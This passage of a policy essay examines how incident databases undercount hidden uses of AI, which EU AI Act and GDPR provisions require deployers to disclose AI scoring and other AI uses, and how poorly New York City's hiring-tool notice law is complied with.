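The database counts only the hidden tools that outsiders discover, so it can't show how many remain hidden. It would have 50 incidents if employers secretly used 1,000 scoring tools and outsiders discovered 50 of them, but also if employers secretly used only 60 and outsiders discovered 50. A rising count could therefore mean that deployers had become more secretive, or that lawyers and reporters had become better at catching them. If Kistler and Bhaumik win, for example, other applicants will have a reason to sue, and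 the number of recorded cases could rise just as employers start to disclose their tools.

Hadan and colleagues acknowledge that incidents involving internal processes are absent or underrepresented in their data because developers and deployers disclose so little. Richards, Benn and Zilka similarly warn in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that sampling bias heavily affects statistics from the AIID.

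Public records probably understate undisclosed use more than the label's other two meanings, even though it does the most damage to a person's chance of redress. An applicant who asks for her score and is refused knows that the employer has withheld something, and she can tell a reporter. A deployer that cannot explain its model can openly admit it. Only undisclosed use keeps people from discovering the problem.

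Incident databases are also more likely to record concealment that accompanies an obvious harm. The AIID has recently added two cases, one in Maryland and one in Florida, in which police reportedly arrested the wrong person after a face recognition match. A wrongful arrest gives the victim and her lawyer every reason to ask how the police chose her. If the match is correct and the police do not mention it, the defendant has much less reason to ask, and the case may never be recorded. Even a wrongful arrest can take years to appear in the database. The Maryland incident dates from June 2021, and the AIID's editors added it in 2026.

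The recorded dates of concealed practices are also misleading. The editors dated the Eightfold incident to 20 January 2026, when the applicants filed their complaint, because the alleged practice was continuous. Kistler says she had been applying since 2022 to companies that use Eightfold. The editors created the record only in July, almost six months after Reuters covered the lawsuit. A chart of such incidents by date would show when concealment ended or when somebody challenged it.

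A single record can also cover many decisions. Kistler and Bhaumik say Eightfold has more than 100 customers, including Starbucks and Morgan Stanley. The AIID lists the allegations about all of them as one incident, just as it does a single newspaper article written with undisclosed help from Copilot.

To get more reports from developers and deployers, Hadan and colleagues suggest either a confidential database that accepts anonymous submissions, as in aviation, or a legal duty to report, like the 72-hour deadline for certain data breaches under EU privacy law. Either might work for accidents, but they seem less suited to deliberate secrecy, since a deployer that hides a tool from applicants is unlikely to report itself for hiding it. The researchers' proposal to protect and reward whistleblowers is more promising here, because an employee can know about a hidden system without having chosen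 to hide it. Only three of the 202 cases involved whistleblowers, so there is plenty of room for more.

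## Which concealment the EU AI Act forbids

The EU AI Act sets separate duties to inform people, each limited to certain systems, rather than forbidding concealment in general. Most of the duties that would help a rejected job applicant do not apply yet. Legislators postponed them in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October only one such standard had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

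The main rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, now start on 2 December 2027. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Disclosures already in force

Article 50 deals with undisclosed use and has applied since 2 August 2026. Two of its duties apply to providers, the Act's term for developers. They must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, and they must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Providers whose generators were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

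A shop that uses another company's chatbot therefore has no duty of its own under Article 50 to announce it. If the shop builds the chatbot and runs it under its own name, it becomes the provider, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines also limit the duty to direct, two-way exchanges. An employee who uses an AI tool to help answer customers does not have to mention it, and background decision-support systems fall outside the duty. The hypothetical supermarket chain's hiring tool would also fall outside it, because the applicant submits a form and has no exchange with the software that scores it.

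The other two duties fall on deployers. Those that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by physical features, must tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that deployers need not give the purpose, and that the duty also applies if they analyse recordings afterwards. Article 5 bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, even when people are told about it. Article 50 does not cover all biometrics. A shop's face recognition system that looks for banned shoplifters comes under the high-risk rules instead, because it identifies individuals rather than sorting them into groups.

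Deployers must also label deepfakes, and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for its publication. The reviewer has to examine the substance, not just the spelling. Deepfakes in satirical, artistic and fictional works must still be disclosed, but in a way that does not spoil the work.

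Other exceptions are broader. Providers do not have to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. People who use AI privately have no duties as deployers, even if they post a deepfake on social media. Researchers can omit the notices for systems they developed solely for research.

All four duties also have an exception for law enforcement. A police force need not tell people that it is using emotion recognition on them if the law permits that use to detect, prevent or investigate crime. A chatbot that the law authorises for the same purposes need not disclose that it is AI, unless the public uses it to report crimes.

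### Notice of high-risk decisions

Article 26(11) comes closest to addressing the applicant's problem. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people it is using the system. Because the duty applies even when the system only helps, an employer could not avoid it by having a recruiter confirm each rejection. Article 26(7) also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

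For police systems, Article 26(11) refers to a 2016 directive on data protection in law enforcement. Under that directive, national law may allow the police to delay, restrict or omit information, for example to protect an investigation. The Act therefore does not guarantee that a defendant will learn that a face recognition match led the police to her.

Many existing tools will remain exempt even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model, so the supermarket chain could apparently buy a tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2026, and tell applicants nothing about it. Vendors update hiring software often, so the effect of the exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change.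 Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Explanations, registration and opaque models

The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) addresses withheld information by entitling a person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one used in critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law may make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

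The applicant has to ask for the explanation, and she will do so only if she knows about the tool. It is also unclear how much the explanation would tell her. The chain could say that the software scored her 41 out of 100 and that recruiters saw only applicants with 50 or more. That would explain the system's role, but courts may have to decide whether the "main elements" include whatever lowered her score. The European Union's *Recital 171* (2024) supports a broad reading, since it requires an explanation that gives people a basis for exercising their rights.

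Under Article 49, public bodies must also register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database before they begin. The public can consult the database, except for a restricted section on law enforcement, migration and border control. Private deployers do not have to register their use, so the database would include the provider's entry for the hiring tool but would not show that the chain had bought it.

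Article 13 is the Act's main provision on model opacity. It requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. Providers owe this to the deployer, not to the applicant. They may still sell a model that nobody can fully explain, as long as a personnel manager can interpret the score and use it properly.

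Articles 49 and 86 have formally applied since August 2026, because the omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 26. But those sections also contain the rule that determines which systems are high-risk, and Article 111 exempts most systems already on the market. A deployer could therefore argue strongly that neither Article 49 nor Article 86 has any practical effect before December 2027.

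| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from | Meaning it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot notice, Art. 50(1) | Provider | 2 August 2026 | Undisclosed use |
| Machine-readable marks, Art. 50(2) | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Undisclosed use |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, Art. 50(3) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Undisclosed use |
| Deepfakes and published text, Art. 50(4) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Undisclosed use |
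| Notice to workers, Art. 26(7) | Employer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Undisclosed use |
| Notice of high-risk decisions, Art. 26(11) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | Undisclosed use |
| Explanation of a decision, Art. 86 | Deployer | 2 August 2026 formally; probably 2 December 2027 in effect | Withheld information |
| Registration of use, Art. 49 | Public bodies | 2 August 2026 formally; probably 2 December 2027 in effect | Withheld information, and some undisclosed use |
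| Information for deployers, Art. 13 | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Model opacity |

A company that breaches Article 13, 26 or 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Banned practices, such as emotion recognition at work, carry a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Each member state decides whether, and how much, its public bodies can be fined.

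Article 86 is not among the provisions that carry the €15 million maximum fine, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law. The omnibus gave the EU's AI Office power to fine companies for breaches of any provision, but the office supervises only a narrow group of systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. The office can act against a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group of companies.

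### What data protection law already requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered part of the gap since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it permits such a decision, the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. Under Articles 13 to 15, the organisation responsible for the data must tell people that such decision-making exists and give them meaningful information about its logic and consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects the data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks for the information.

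In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit too weak. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company might show how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

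That goes further than the wording of Article 86. It also helps with model opacity, because a company can change one input and see how the score changes even if nobody understands the model's internal workings. If the applicant learned that the correct employment dates would have raised her score from 41 to 60, she would have a good reason to contest the rejection.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An employer whose recruiters give real consideration to every application may therefore fall outside it, and the specific duty to disclose automated decisions may then not apply. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court narrowed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning might make the vendor of a hiring tool directly answerable to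 applicants. Article 26(11) of the AI Act will add most where the software only assists recruiters and they remain free to override it.

### Two cases under the Act

If the secret scoring alleged against Eightfold took place in the EU in 2028, with a product launched that year, the employers would be deployers of a high-risk system, and Article 26(11) would require them to tell applicants about it. A vendor's name in a web address would hardly count as notice. If the allegations were true, the employers would breach this duty even if every score was accurate. An applicant could also ask for an explanation under Article 86, and Eightfold would have to give the employers the information that Article 13 requires. The same conduct in 2026 would probably not breach the AI Act, although it might breach the GDPR.

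Two Australian newspapers withdrew an opinion article after undisclosed use of Copilot. Had they published it in the EU, they would probably not have breached Article 50 of the Act. The article would not have needed a label if an editor had reviewed its substance and the publisher had accepted legal responsibility for it. This exemption does not seem to require that the editor knew about Copilot, though readers might reasonably feel deceived. If the editor had only corrected the grammar, the article would have needed a label.

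An annotator could give both incidents the same transparency label, so the label alone does not establish a breach. Concealment can be lawful because an exception applies or because the relevant rule had not yet taken effect. The label may also refer to an opaque model that the deployer is free to use.

### When concealment is a serious incident

Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to notify national authorities of serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, as Latham & Watkins explain. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. Freshfields list them as death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect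 fundamental rights.

The last outcome could in principle include concealment. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and an employer that hides a fully automated hiring decision infringes the GDPR's duty to inform. The definition covers an "incident" as well as a "malfunction", so the system need not have broken down.

Causation is hard to show because an incident involving the system must lead to the infringement, and when a manager decides not to mention a hiring tool, the infringement comes from the manager's decision. A tool that works as intended but is kept secret is therefore unlikely to qualify. The argument is stronger if the system itself caused the nondisclosure, for instance because a software fault stopped it from sending notices the employer had set up.

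Concealment is more likely to matter as part of another incident. If the secret tool also rejected women because of their sex, the discrimination would be the infringement, and the secrecy would explain why nobody had noticed. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 supports this view. In financial services, only incidents involving fundamental rights require an additional report under the AI Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations as examples.

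Even then, the provider can report an incident only if it learns of it. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities, but this duty is in Article 26 and so starts only in December 2027. Article 73 has the same problem with dates as Article 86. Because providers report to authorities, not to the public, a report might not reach the AIID or AIAAIC.

### Whether employers obey notice rules

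New York City has a rule similar to Article 26(11). Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to notify candidates, commission a yearly audit of the tool for race and sex bias, and publish a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents as a job applicant would. They checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13 (about 3%).

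The 97% of employers without a notice did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a notice might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

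The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in roughly two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right department.

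The auditors' 17 potential cases make it hard to believe that there were only two complaints because few employers broke the law. A regulator that waits for complaints will miss the employers that hide their tools most successfully.

The EU rule is stronger than New York's in some respects. It covers tools that merely assist a decision, and its maximum fine is far above New York's $1,500 per violation. Providers can exempt some Annex III systems by judging that they pose no significant risk, but they cannot exempt systems that profile people, such as tools that score applicants. But a researcher who finds no notice on a European employer's website in 2028 will face the same uncertainty as the students in New York, because private employers do not have to register the tools they use. To find out, a market surveillance authority would have to inspect employers that nobody has complained about,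 or ask vendors for their customer lists.
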